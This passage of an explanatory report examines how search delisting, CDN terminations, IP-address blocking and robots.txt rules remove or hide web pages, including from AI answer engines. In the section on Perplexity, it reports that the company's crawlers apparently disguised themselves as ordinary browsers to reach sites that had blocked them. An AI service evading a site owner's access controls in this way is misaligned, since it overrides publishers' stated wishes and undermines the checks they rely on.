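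Urban and colleagues also describe a music service they call SoundLocker, which received thousands of notices a week through Google after it stopped paying for copyright filtering software. Its chief executive said almost all were grossly inaccurate. Google cancelled the service's advertising account while still holding $400,000 of the company's revenue. This is the chief executive's account, and the site did host some pirated music, but it shows that a large number of notices can harm a site whether or not each one is correct.

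### The right to be forgotten

European privacy law gives individuals a different way to remove a link. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, objected that a search for his name still brought up old newspaper announcements about the forced sale of his property. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people may ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information is inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public's interest in it outweighs their privacy. The ruling left the search company to weigh the two.

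*Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google handles delisting requests. Requesters verify their identity, list the links and the searches that lead to them, and explain their connection to the pages. At least one human reviewer then decides, with no automation. The reviewer considers whether the request is valid, who is asking, what the page contains and where it comes from. Politicians have a weaker claim to delisting than private people, and information about a violent crime is harder to get delisted than a home address.

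Suppose a local newspaper reported that the vet had been convicted of neglecting animals. If the vet won a delisting request, Google would remove the story only from results for searches that include the vet's name, and only on its European sites and for people searching from the vet's country. Someone who searched for the town and "vet convicted" could still find it. The French privacy regulator wanted Google to apply delistings worldwide, but in September 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not require this.

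The procedure favours the requester over the publisher. A reviewer may ask the requester for more detail, but Bertram and colleagues mention no step at which the publisher has a say. A requester whom Google turns down can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Searchers learn little from Bing's notice about these removals. Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests* explains that Bing links to it at the bottom of every results page in the countries concerned, whether or not anything is missing. Showing the notice only on affected pages would reveal who had asked.

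Between May 2014 and May 2019, 502,648 people asked Google to delist 3.2 million links. Google agreed to delist about 1.4 million of them (44.5%). The rate ranged from 3% for pages about a politician's platform to 100% for pages revealing someone's medical status. About 17% of the removals concerned the requester's legal history, which includes acquittals as well as convictions. The 1,000 most frequent requesters, many of them law firms and reputation management services, made up 0.2% of requesters but accounted for 16% of the links.

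These figures are the clearest evidence that lawful pages disappear from search results, because the right exists to limit access to lawfully published information, even if it is true. The lawful page is the intended target, so this is not overblocking. Whether it is a loss depends on one's view of the balance Google struck in each case, which outsiders can't judge because Google can't publish the pages without undoing the protection it gave. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Google, and the data end in 2019.

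### Court orders and government demands

A judge has usually reviewed a court order before it reaches the search engine, but the search company may not be a party to the case. Google gives an example from Australia, where a law firm sent it 15 court orders about copyright infringement and asked it to delist 104 links. Google delisted 79 of them under its own practices for orders directed at someone else. The weedkiller's maker could similarly sue the vet for defamation, win and send the judgment to Google. The vet could contest the case, but only if the vet knew about it. Some people forge court orders instead of suing, a tactic that Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Censorship whac-a-mole* lists among the known ways to remove search results.

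Governments often request removals without going through a court. IANS's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026) reports that Indian authorities and courts sent Google 4,006 requests in the first half of 2026, covering 65,091 items. Police agencies sent 72% and courts 17%. The most common ground was defamation. Google removed 21,298 items, took no action on 19,402 and said it had too little information to act on another 17,473. Only Russia and South Korea sent more requests. The figures cover all of Google's services, and 85% of the requests concerned YouTube, so they are better evidence of how Google responds to state pressure than of what search users lose.

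The counts of government requests in transparency reports also leave out filtering that companies do without a specific request. Chinese law requires search companies to filter banned subjects from their results themselves, and Microsoft runs a version of Bing in China under those rules.

### Why the rates of removal differ so much

The companies comply far more readily with some kinds of request than with others:

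| Request | Service and period | Links or items requested | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Google Search, 2025 | about 5 billion | 54%, plus about 35% blocked before indexing |
| Copyright | Bing, January–June 2026 | 254.7 million | 99.7% |
| Right to be forgotten | Google Search, 2014–2019 | 3.2 million | 44.5% |
| Indian courts and authorities | All Google services, January–June 2026 | 65,091 | 33% |

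In 2025, Google took no action on about 3% of the copyright links, and most of the rest were duplicates. Bing's rate excludes notices that Microsoft rejected at a first check, so the true rate is somewhat lower.

Companies' incentive to remove links explains part of the pattern. American copyright law allows very high damages even when the owner can't prove a loss, and a company avoids them by complying with the removal notice. Under the right to be forgotten, the company must instead weigh a person's privacy against the public's access to information. Those requests covered about 47,000 links a month between 2015 and 2019, few enough for people to handle, while copyright owners sent Google about 550 million links a month in mid-2026.

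The other explanation for the high removal rate is that most copyright notices are valid. If a company reports ten million pages of pirated books in a day, a search engine should accept nearly all of those reports. The rate therefore doesn't show by itself that Google and Microsoft remove lawful pages out of caution. The false notices against Press Gazette are better evidence, because a search engine removed an article based on a claim that a quick look at the Reddit post would have disproved.

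### What delisting protects, and what stays up

One argument for delisting is that it helps copyright owners who can't afford a lawsuit. A photographer or small publisher whose work appears on a foreign pirate site has little hope of suing, and a free form that works within hours is often the only remedy. The American Bar Association's *Beyond DMCA*, an article written from Google's side, presents the law as a way to protect people who make a living from creative work while letting the internet grow. Dominic Young, the chief executive of the payments company Axate, told Waugh that the system still puts too much of the burden on copyright owners, who have to search the whole internet for stolen copies and usually get nothing beyond a removal.

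Delisting makes piracy less convenient but doesn't stop it. Both the copyright owners and the companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed said that determined users go straight to the sites they know. Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books, has at least three addresses that differ only in the letters after the last dot. Google has removed at least 90% of the links that publishers reported at these three addresses in 2026, more than 80 million for each.

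Delisting can matter more to private individuals than to companies. Ordinary private people made the requests behind 84% of the links, and minors made up 6% of those who used the right to be forgotten. Someone acquitted of a crime ten years ago may still lose a job because the arrest is the first result for their name. Delisting is a milder remedy than deletion because the page stays online for historians and journalists who know what they are looking for.

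The system fails some people by leaving material up. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so someone whose former partner posts an intimate picture may have no copyright claim. A 2025 paper by Eric Gilbert and coauthors, listed by the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, argues that the DMCA doesn't work for these victims and that they need new laws to get such images taken down faster. Google also refused to delist about 1.8 million links in five years under the right to be forgotten. Some of those links may have been harmful and of no use to the public, but nobody outside the company has been able to review them.

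## When delivery networks drop or block websites

A delisted page still opens for anyone who has its address, but a page behind a content delivery network (CDN) can stop opening even for them. Sometimes the CDN drops the site as a customer. In other cases the CDN still serves the site, but internet providers block an IP address that it shares with a pirate stream or some other target. A dropped site has at least attracted someone's attention, while most sites blocked because of a shared address did nothing to attract it.

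### What a CDN does

Suppose the vet's blog uses Cloudflare, one of the largest CDNs. When a reader opens the blog, the browser looks up the blog's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets back an IP address, the number networks use to route traffic. For a site behind a CDN, that address leads to one of the CDN's servers instead of the company that hosts the site's files. The browser's request includes the site's name, and the server returns a stored copy of the page or fetches it from the host.

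This makes the blog faster and hides the host's address. Hiding the address helps against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with so many requests that it stops responding. The CDN receives the requests instead and filters out the malicious ones. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) points out that a teenager with ten dollars can hire a service to launch such an attack.

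If Cloudflare dropped the vet, the blog's files would still be on its host. The vet could point the blog's domain name at another CDN, or directly at the host, and the blog would come back, though it might load more slowly. That might be enough for a blog nobody wants to attack. But in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* (2017), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that anyone who upsets people online without a network like Cloudflare's in front of their site "will be knocked offline".

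### Three sites that Cloudflare dropped

Cloudflare has dropped at least three sites without a court order. The first was the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, in August 2017. Cloudflare stopped relaying its traffic and answering DNS lookups for its domain. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the tipping point was a claim by the site's operators that the company secretly supported their ideology.

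Most of Prince's post explains why the decision was dangerous. Hackers had asked Cloudflare to get out of the way so they could attack the site, and Prince didn't want people like that deciding what stays online. Prince also expected governments to become harder to refuse, because Cloudflare had always stated in its transparency reports that it had never dropped a customer under political pressure. Fortune (2017) reported that Prince called the decision "arbitrary" in an internal email. The same article describes EFF's worry that security services often have few competitors and "have little claim to be publishers". This worry extends Balkin's point about intermediaries to CDNs.

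In August 2019 Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a barely moderated forum where the man suspected of a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, appeared to have posted a statement just before the attack. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law and that dropping it "takes heat off of us" but does nothing about the hatred. After Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer earlier, that site soon came back through a competitor and boasted of more readers than ever.

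By 31 August 2022 Cloudflare had decided that it should not have the power to drop websites over what they publish. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak compared its security services to a telephone line, which the phone company doesn't cut off because a customer says awful things. They wrote that after each of the first two terminations, authoritarian governments tried much more often to get Cloudflare to drop human rights organisations, often quoting its own justifications back to it.

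Three days later Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members had harassed trans people, autistic people and others for years. In early August a member had sent Canadian police a false report that the trans activist and streamer Clara Sorrenti had committed murders, and Sorrenti then started a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. The Associated Press (2022) called the decision an about-face. Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) denied that the campaign was the direct reason. It cited an "immediate threat to human life" from increasingly aggressive posts and said that the police were moving too slowly. The company again called its decision dangerous and warned against treating it as a precedent.

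The 8chan decision comes close to collateral censorship as this report defines it, because Prince admits both that the forum may have been lawful and that dropping it relieved pressure on Cloudflare. Kiwi Farms is harder to classify. If the threats there were as serious as Cloudflare believed, some of the posts were probably crimes, but Cloudflare blocked the whole forum.

Cloudflare also faces the opposite complaint, that it drops far too few sites. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, criticises the company for presenting itself as a neutral "pass-through" utility and contrasts it with Amazon Web Services, which has explicit prohibitions.

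Cloudflare's reluctance is odd at first sight. Most of its customers pay nothing, so b, the gain from carrying any one of them, is about zero. By the inequality given earlier, the company should drop a customer at the slightest risk, yet it gets thousands of calls a day to end service over offensive content and says that it generally refuses. One reason is that L is small, because most recent content laws exempt security services. Another is that removal has a cost, which the simple inequality left out. If dropping a site in public invites further demands that cost the company c, it should remove only when

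p × L > b + c.

With the earlier L of 10,000 and b of 0.01, a c of 50 raises the threshold from one in a million to about one in 200. The 50 is only illustrative, but Prince and Starzak's account of the governments suggests that c is well above zero for Cloudflare. It should be close to zero for an answer engine that silently leaves out a source, since people can't cite a removal they haven't seen.

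### What happened to Kiwi Farms

Vu and colleagues, at the Universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh, had collected the forum's public posts for years, so they could follow what happened as one company after another withdrew. They combined 10.1 million posts with messages from the forum's Telegram channels and estimates of web traffic.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Posts on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | DDoS attack | down about 35%, back to normal the next day |
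| 3 September | Cloudflare drops the forum | down about 20% |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, drops it too | much steeper fall |
| 18–26 September | none of the forum's addresses works | none |
| 23–29 October | Zayo, a major network carrier, blocks it | none |
| 22 December | internet providers discard its traffic | down about 70% |

The forum lost only a fifth of its posts when Cloudflare alone withdrew, because the same content was still available at a Russian address. It went offline only after several other companies also withdrew. The operator then built a filter against attacks, moved the forum to their own hosting company and routed its traffic through other carriers.

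By the end of 2022, the forum's posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. The study also reports that about 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members, but these two groups include all 57,589 people who had posted since the records began in 2013. Many of the casual users must have left years before anyone tried to close the forum. The daily counts are better evidence, though Vu and colleagues add that activity returned to its old level at some point in 2023. The forum then moved mainly to the dark web for part of that year.

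The campaign also had drawbacks. Worldwide searches for the forum's name rose sevenfold for a few days after Cloudflare's announcement. The 1,488 newcomers who joined after that wrote posts that scored two to two and a half times higher for toxicity in their first two weeks. A neo-Nazi group in New Zealand also lost its service because it used the same hosting company. It is unknown whether the forum's victims suffered less harassment, because there are no data on what members did offline.

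Committed members followed Kiwi Farms through five or six domain names. A vet with a blog doesn't have followers like that, or an operator who will build a private network. Dropping an ordinary site could therefore do it more lasting damage than Kiwi Farms suffered from the effort against it, the largest of its kind so far.

### Blocking an address that many sites share

When a court or regulator wants to block a website in its country, internet providers can do it in three ways. They can make their DNS servers withhold the site's IP address, cut connections whose requests contain the site's name, or discard all traffic to the IP address. The last method also blocks every other site at that address. Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) compares it to stopping the mail for a whole skyscraper because of one tenant.

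Cloudflare looked up 255 million website names in September 2022 and found that they used about 16 million addresses, an average of 16 names each. But about 7.1 million addresses had a single name, while fewer than ten addresses were enough to reach 51 million names, an average of more than five million each. Blocking one address can therefore affect a single site or a sizeable part of the web. The blocker can't easily tell which, because a full list would require looking up every name from every location, and the answers change constantly.

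In late August 2022, Austrian internet providers blocked 11 of Cloudflare's IP addresses because copyright holders wanted 14 sites blocked. This made thousands of other sites unreachable for two days. Cloudflare attributes the blocks to a court order. It had no notice of the order and learned the cause from the media.

According to TorrentFreak (2023), the Austrian telecoms regulator ruled a year later that blocking an IP address after a warning from a film company had broken the EU's net neutrality rules because of the risk to other sites, and that copyright holders would have to use DNS blocks instead from then on. In one of the decisions of 7 August 2023, the Telekom-Control-Kommission accepted a provider's DNS blocks of two named domains as lawful. The regulator publishes every blocking decision with the domains affected.

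Spain's blocking of pirate football streams has caused the same problem since 2025. The football league LaLiga puts its losses from illegal streaming at about €200 million a year. Together with the telecoms company Telefónica, it obtained a court order that makes internet providers block the streams during matches. *90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025) reports that this has cut off numerous lawful websites that use Cloudflare. It gives a count for Italy but not for Spain.

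### Italy's Piracy Shield

Piracy Shield is a platform on which copyright holders report the addresses and domain names of illegal streams. A 2023 law requires Italian internet providers to block every reported address and domain name within 30 minutes. Neither the providers nor the regulator, AGCOM, checks a report first, although the copyright holder must file evidence and is responsible for its accuracy. When the platform started, there was no way to ask for a block to be lifted.

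In February 2024, less than a month after Italy's blocking system launched, more than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy after someone reported an address that belonged to Cloudflare. In October 2024, a copyright holder reported a domain name that Google uses to deliver files, and Google Drive and YouTube went down for several hours. Blocking a domain name is more precise than blocking an address, but many people can also depend on a single name.

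Parliament amended the law that month, allowing more blocking in some ways and less in others. Owners can now ask AGCOM to lift a block within five days if they show that nothing illegal is going on. But an address can now be blocked if it is only "predominantly" illegal, a term the law doesn't define, and providers of DNS and virtual private networks must apply the blocks too, wherever they are. In 2025 AGCOM extended the system from football to live films and television series.

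AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocked addresses and has reportedly refused freedom of information requests for it. The researchers had to use a list that somebody had leaked on GitHub and described as random data. They checked the entries against AGCOM's lookup page, which tests one address at a time, and a similar page run by an Italian internet provider. The list was genuine. Of its 10,918 addresses, 10,766 were still blocked in June 2025.

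Next they searched records covering about two billion website names for any that pointed to these addresses. They left out every name that copyright holders had reported, then opened the remaining sites to classify them. Of the 1,931 that responded, 617 were related to streaming and 510 were clearly unrelated. They couldn't classify the other 804, often because the page was empty or closed to visitors. Address blocking accounted for 508 of the 510 unrelated sites.

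Those 508 sites were on only 131 addresses, about four each, though three addresses had more than 60 each. The researchers could not confirm any unrelated sites on the other 10,635 addresses, which made up 98.8% of those blocked. That averages about 0.05 confirmed unrelated sites per blocked address (508 divided by 10,766). Blocking the single Cloudflare address in February 2024 took down almost 80 times as many sites as all the other blocks combined.

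The count of 508 is a lower bound because it leaves out websites that have since closed or that the records don't cover. The researchers also found 665 unrelated sites that the blocks had affected earlier. On average the damage lasted about 320 days.

The harm to readers in Italy was smaller than these totals suggest. Only nine of the 510 sites were Italian, including those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery, and few Italians were probably looking for the rest. The count is better evidence of how the system treats people who never had anything to do with piracy. About a quarter of the blocked addresses were leased, and 451 were still blocked even though they had since passed to a new tenant. These tenants get an address that doesn't work in Italy, and nobody tells them why.

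AGCOM has defended the platform by citing the large number of addresses and domains it has blocked, according to slides from a talk at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. Those totals measure how much the platform blocks more than how well the blocking works. Of 6,630 blocked domain names that Sommese and colleagues could track over time, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address that wasn't on the list.

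France shows that some of the damage is avoidable. It has blocked illegal sports streams since 2022, but for limited periods and after a regulator checked each report, and there have been few complaints. It later passed a law that allows immediate blocking.

Authorities can also order the CDN company itself to block websites. In July 2025 the French media regulator required Cloudflare to block access to 19 web addresses that it linked to Russian media under EU sanctions. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, objected in a September 2026 analysis that the measure reaches only the small share of French people who use Cloudflare's DNS service, and that users can get round it even by accident. A DNS block does not affect other sites that share the same IP address, but it is the easiest kind of block to get round.

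### The finding that address blocking does little harm

Hoang, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2020), in *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade*, concluded by contrast that censoring websites by blocking their addresses would cause "little to no collateral damage". They looked up 8.6 million website names every day for two weeks in 2019, from nine countries. They then worked out what would happen if a censor blocked the addresses of about 1,250 sites that governments often censor, from a list compiled by Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto. Nearly 90% of the addresses hosted only one sensitive site, and none hosted more than 11.

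The Slovak non-profit European Information Society Institute estimated in 2017 that 97% of the 6.5 million web resources blocked in Russia, which used only address blocking, were not the intended targets. Cloudflare cites this estimate to argue against address blocking.

One likely reason for the gap is that Hoang and colleagues seem to have counted only neighbours that were also on the Citizen Lab list, since they describe their result as the number of sensitive domains at each address. If so, a banned news site that shared an address with 5,000 unlisted sites would count as having no neighbours. The same study found one address hosting 382,000 domains, so heavy sharing did occur.

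The choice of sites also matters. The censored sites were spread over 410 hosting companies, 280 of which hosted only one of them. Hoang and colleagues suggest that hosts may avoid putting such sites next to innocent ones because governments' attempts to block them have hurt other customers. Operators of illegal football streams, by contrast, often move between leased and shared addresses that later go to somebody else.

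A third reason is arithmetical. In the 2019 data, 70.5% of the ordinary (IPv4) addresses hosted a single site, but only 17.5% of the sites had an address to themselves. For example, if nine addresses host one site each and a tenth hosts 91, nine out of ten addresses have a single site, but 91 of the 100 sites share an address. Blocking a random address will therefore probably affect only one site, even though a random site very likely shares its address.

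A second test in the 2020 study avoids the first problem by counting all the sites at addresses that security firms block for attacks and spam. Almost half of the addresses hosted one site, and fewer than one in ten hosted more than 100. Like the Italian figures, this supports the view that a typical block does little damage, but it doesn't rule out a rare disaster. If 99 out of 100 blocks hurt nobody and the other one takes down 40,000 sites, the average is 400 sites per block.

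In the 2019 data, popular sites tended to have their own servers, while less popular ones shared. The vet's blog is therefore more exposed than a national newspaper to blocks aimed at other sites, and less likely to have someone on staff who can find out what went wrong. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of the owner of a Russian website that had gone down because it shared an address with a blocked site. The court called the effect on owners of such sites "arbitrary interference" with their rights.

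### Why outsiders can count blocked sites

All these counts depend on blocked websites failing visibly. A reader gets an error, a page that never loads or, at best, a notice. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overt blocking, which tells users what is happening, from covert blocking, which produces misleading errors. Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms overtly, with a page that linked to an explanation. Most address blocks are covert, and Cloudflare says that even its own engineers can't routinely see them.

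An outsider can detect a covert block by requesting the same page from two countries and comparing the results, but the comparison doesn't reveal the reason for the block. In *A Bestiary of Blocking*, Afroz, Javed and colleagues (2018) did this with 7,081 websites before and after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. They found 74 that had loaded normally in three European cities and then stopped. Forty of these showed a notice that named the law and seven more cited legal reasons, but the other 27 gave only vague errors, so the cause of those failures is uncertain.

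A case from Italy shows the same limits. In early February 2024, Piracy Shield blocked an IP address at the German hosting company Hetzner, and a lawful Portuguese hosting provider later rented it. The block disrupted 325 domain names for 16 days in May. The Portuguese company noticed when email to and from its Italian customers stopped working, and it solved the problem by asking Hetzner for a new address. It never learned that Piracy Shield was the cause.

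Testing whether a web page loads from two countries works because we know the page should load, but there is no such standard for an AI answer.

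## Which pages answer engines are allowed to read

Sometimes a page is missing from an AI answer because its publisher used a robots.txt file to tell the engine to stay away. Outsiders can check this, because robots.txt files are public and archives keep old copies. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that about 13% of 668,523 websites sampled in September 2026 had rules for AI crawlers. The share is several times higher among news publishers.

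### Crawlers for training, search and live retrieval

Other AI companies fetch web pages for the same three purposes as OpenAI: training, search indexing and live retrieval. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, describes training as appropriation and AI search as retrieval plus referral. A publisher can therefore reasonably refuse training and still want to appear in answers. Some companies make this possible by running a separate crawler for each purpose:

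| Company | Training | Search index | Live retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | – | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

A robots.txt file addresses each crawler by name. If the vet wants the post to appear in ChatGPT's answers but not to train OpenAI's models, the file needs these lines, in which the slash stands for the whole site:

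```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Robots.txt has been a formal internet standard since 2022, but compliance is still voluntary, and the file has the least effect on live retrieval. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that in December 2025 OpenAI removed its statement that ChatGPT-User follows robots.txt. OpenAI reasons that a person starts these visits, so the rules "may not apply". Even if the vet disallows every OpenAI crawler, ChatGPT may still open the post when a user asks about it.

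In February 2026, Anthropic committed to having all three of its crawlers follow robots.txt. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs*, the company warns that sites blocking Claude-User may become less visible when users ask Claude to search. It also advises against blocking its IP addresses, because that would stop its crawlers from reading a site's robots.txt file.

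There is a case for each policy. ChatGPT-User behaves somewhat like a browser, since it opens a page because one person wanted something from it. But someone who reads ChatGPT's account of the page instead of opening it in a browser may never see its advertisements or subscribe.

The disagreement also affects how to read figures on compliance. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies, found in August 2026 that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed. If some of those were live fetches, which OpenAI openly exempts, the figure overstates how often companies break their own promises.

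### What a CDN can enforce

A CDN can enforce the request a site makes in robots.txt. Suppose the vet's blog is on Cloudflare and ChatGPT-User requests the post. Cloudflare can read the name the crawler gives, compare its IP address with the list OpenAI publishes, and apply the vet's setting. If the vet has blocked live retrieval, the crawler gets an error, regardless of OpenAI's policy on robots.txt.

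Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, so its default settings affect what every answer engine can read. In July 2025 it made blocking AI crawlers the default. A year later, in *Your site, your rules* (2026), it replaced that single setting with separate ones for Search, Training, and Agent, with Agent covering programs that act for a person in real time. It also announced that from 15 September new sites would block training and agent crawlers on pages with ads, reasoning that ads show the owner wants human visitors.

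By August Cloudflare had settled on milder default settings for new customers. Those who report earning money from advertisements start with AI training disallowed, and all others start with no restrictions, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026).

Google, Apple and Microsoft are harder to handle, because each uses one crawler for both search and training. Cloudflare's July plan would have shut out all three crawlers wherever a customer blocked training, so a publisher who objected to training would have vanished from Google. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes the four settings for training that replaced this plan in September:

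| Setting for training | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | get in | get in |
| Disallow AI Training | get an error | get in for search, with a no-training rule in robots.txt |
| Block on pages with ads | get an error on those pages | get an error on those pages |
| Block | get an error | get an error, for search as well |

For Google, Apple and Microsoft, the Disallow setting relies on trust, because their crawlers still fetch the page and only the companies know what they do with it afterwards. Google and Apple honour the no-training rule. Microsoft does not yet support it but aims to from early 2027, and Cloudflare lets Bingbot in meanwhile.

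In return, Cloudflare requires a company with a combined crawler to honour no-training requests, let sites opt out of AI summaries, report which pages it made available for training, and show that refusing training doesn't hurt a site in search. In June 2026, under pressure from the British competition regulator, Google introduced a switch for opting out of AI summaries. As of August, no major company offered the page-by-page reports.

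About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, but under 1% opt out of search, so most owners who object to AI companies seem to object to training and not to appearing in results. But the Block setting now also blocks Google and Bing, so a vet who picks it to keep a post out of training data loses every reader they send.

### Charging crawlers

Cloudflare also began letting sites charge crawlers for access in July 2025, in a private trial called Pay Per Crawl. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) explains that the site owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers have to pay it. When one of those crawlers requests a page, it gets a message that payment is required, and it can accept the price to receive the page.

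The price of a crawl turned out to be a poor measure of a page's value. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy writes for Cloudflare that a crawler may fetch a page once for an engine that cites it in thousands of answers, or repeatedly for an engine that never uses it. Since July 2026, Cloudflare has been reshaping the scheme into Pay Per Use. One partner, Ceramic.ai, pays publishers when their content appears in its search results. Another, You.com, lets AI agents buy single pieces of premium content. Conroy calls this an experiment, and neither partner is among the largest answer engines.

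### The dispute with Perplexity

A CDN can apply a site owner's settings only to crawlers it recognises. In 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers that presented themselves as an ordinary browser, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. According to PPC Land, Perplexity denied training AI models, but a site can also object to an engine reading its pages for live answers.

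Losing verified status now has more serious consequences for a bot, because Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. Cloudflare is not neutral, since it sells the blocking and is building a business on payments for access.

Cloudflare has also said that companies in Perplexity's position have an incentive to be evasive. Few sites are willing to block Googlebot, so Google gets their pages for its AI products as well as its search index. Newer companies lack this leverage over publishers and can lose access if they label their crawlers honestly.

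### Signals about use

Ordinary robots.txt rules specify which crawlers may fetch a page but not how they may use it. In September 2025 Cloudflare added three signals to the file that site owners can set to yes or no: "search" for an index with links, "ai-train" for training, and "ai-input" for using the page in an AI answer. Cloudflare (2025) said more than 3.8 million domains already used its service for writing robots.txt files.

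The standard text of those files set search to yes and training to no, and left out ai-input. Under Cloudflare's rules, a missing signal expresses no preference, so these sites took no position on AI answers. In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing another signal, "use", and set it to "reference" in the files of every site on the service. "Reference" permits indexing, excerpts and links back, but summarising a page requires "full". Read literally, Cloudflare's default now withholds millions of site owners' permission for answer engines to summarise their pages, and many of the owners probably don't know it.

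Nobody has to obey these signals. When they first appeared, Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews* noted that it was unclear whether Google would comply. OpenAI plans to support a new no-training signal shared by several companies. Until it does, Search Engine World advises sites that want to stay out of OpenAI's training to keep using the rule for GPTBot.

### Who blocks, and what the engines send readers to

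Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, examined how this blocking affects the traffic that AI services send to news sites. They followed 8,082 news and media domains each month from January 2022 to December 2025. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation, rated each outlet's accuracy and political slant. The marketing firm SEMrush estimated monthly visits from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude, Grok and traditional search. Old robots.txt files came from the web archives Wayback Machine and Common Crawl.

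A site counted as blocking an engine if it refused the engine's search crawler or its live retrieval program. Refusing only GPTBot didn't count, because GPTBot collects pages for training. The researchers couldn't see blocks that exist only at a CDN, so some sites they treated as open were probably closed.

To compare how widely each service spreads its visitors, Zhou and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which economists normally use to measure how concentrated a market is. It squares each site's share of the visits, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

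HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If ten sites each get 10% of the visits, the HHI is 10 × 10², or 1,000. If one site gets 55% and the other nine get 5% each, it rises to 3,250. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equally large sites that would produce the same HHI, which is ten in the first case and about three in the second.

In 2025 traditional search had a concentration score of 57, equivalent to visits spread evenly across about 175 sites. Among the AI services, Grok had the lowest score at 166 (about 60 sites) and Perplexity the highest at 475 (about 21). People who follow links from Perplexity therefore reach a much narrower range of news sites than people who use Google. But in both cases the largest fifth of sites received roughly 95% of the visits, so small outlets were already getting very little traffic from traditional search.

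On average, the AI services sent people to more accurate outlets than traditional search did. They scored between 1.68 and 2.18 on a scale from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), while search scored 2.50. Most had a political slant close to that of search. Claude's was further left, at −0.72 compared with −0.43 for search, but both are near the centre of a scale from −10 to +10.

These comparisons depend on one organisation's judgement of whole outlets, and a good newspaper can publish a bad article. They also depend on what people use each service for. Newspapers received 23.6% of the visits from search but only 6–13% of those from AI services. Zhou and colleagues suggest that blocking may explain this. Another likely reason is that many people type a newspaper's name into Google to reach its front page, which few would do in a chatbot. Academic journals received 1.7% of the visits from search and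 10–16% of those from AI services.

By December 2025, 2,613 of the sites had blocked ChatGPT at some point and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, but only 484 had blocked Claude and 271 Grok. Outlets rated high or very high for accuracy made up 54.5% of the sample and 85–97% of the blockers, depending on the service. Newspapers and centrist or slightly left-leaning outlets were also over-represented among the blockers, while the smallest fifth of sites made up at most 8% of them.

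*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reports the same divide. It found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

When reliable outlets block answer engines, the engines have a worse pool of sites to draw from. Zhou and colleagues calculated the average accuracy of the sites that remained open, weighting each site by its 2022 search traffic so that later changes in ranking or readers' interests couldn't affect the result. The pools available to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less accurate and moved politically to the right, but Gemini's stayed about the same on both measures.

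A worse pool of outlets doesn't necessarily lead to worse answers. The outlets Perplexity sent people to became only slightly less accurate, and they stayed more accurate than those from traditional search throughout. The engine seems to have made up for much of the loss by choosing among the good outlets that were left.

### What a block costs

Zhou and colleagues estimated the effect of a block using Perplexity, which had the longest run of data and many blocks at different dates. Their method, difference-in-differences, works like the earlier comparison of English and German Wikipedia traffic, but compares sites that blocked Perplexity with sites that hadn't. Suppose a newspaper got 100 visits a month from Perplexity before its block and 60 afterwards, while comparable sites that stayed open went from 100 to 115. The newspaper would probably have reached 115 too, so it lost an estimated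 55 visits a month, or 48%, because of the block.

The estimated drop in traffic was between 46% and 48%, depending on the statistical method. The estimates are based on 2,309 sites that blocked Perplexity and 5,427 that never did. Traffic to the two groups had followed the same trend in the year before a block, which makes it more likely that the block caused the drop. The exact percentage is less certain. SEMrush estimates visits rather than counting them, and the researchers added one to every figure before taking logarithms so that they could include months without visits. This makes the percentage depend partly on how many sites had few or no visits.

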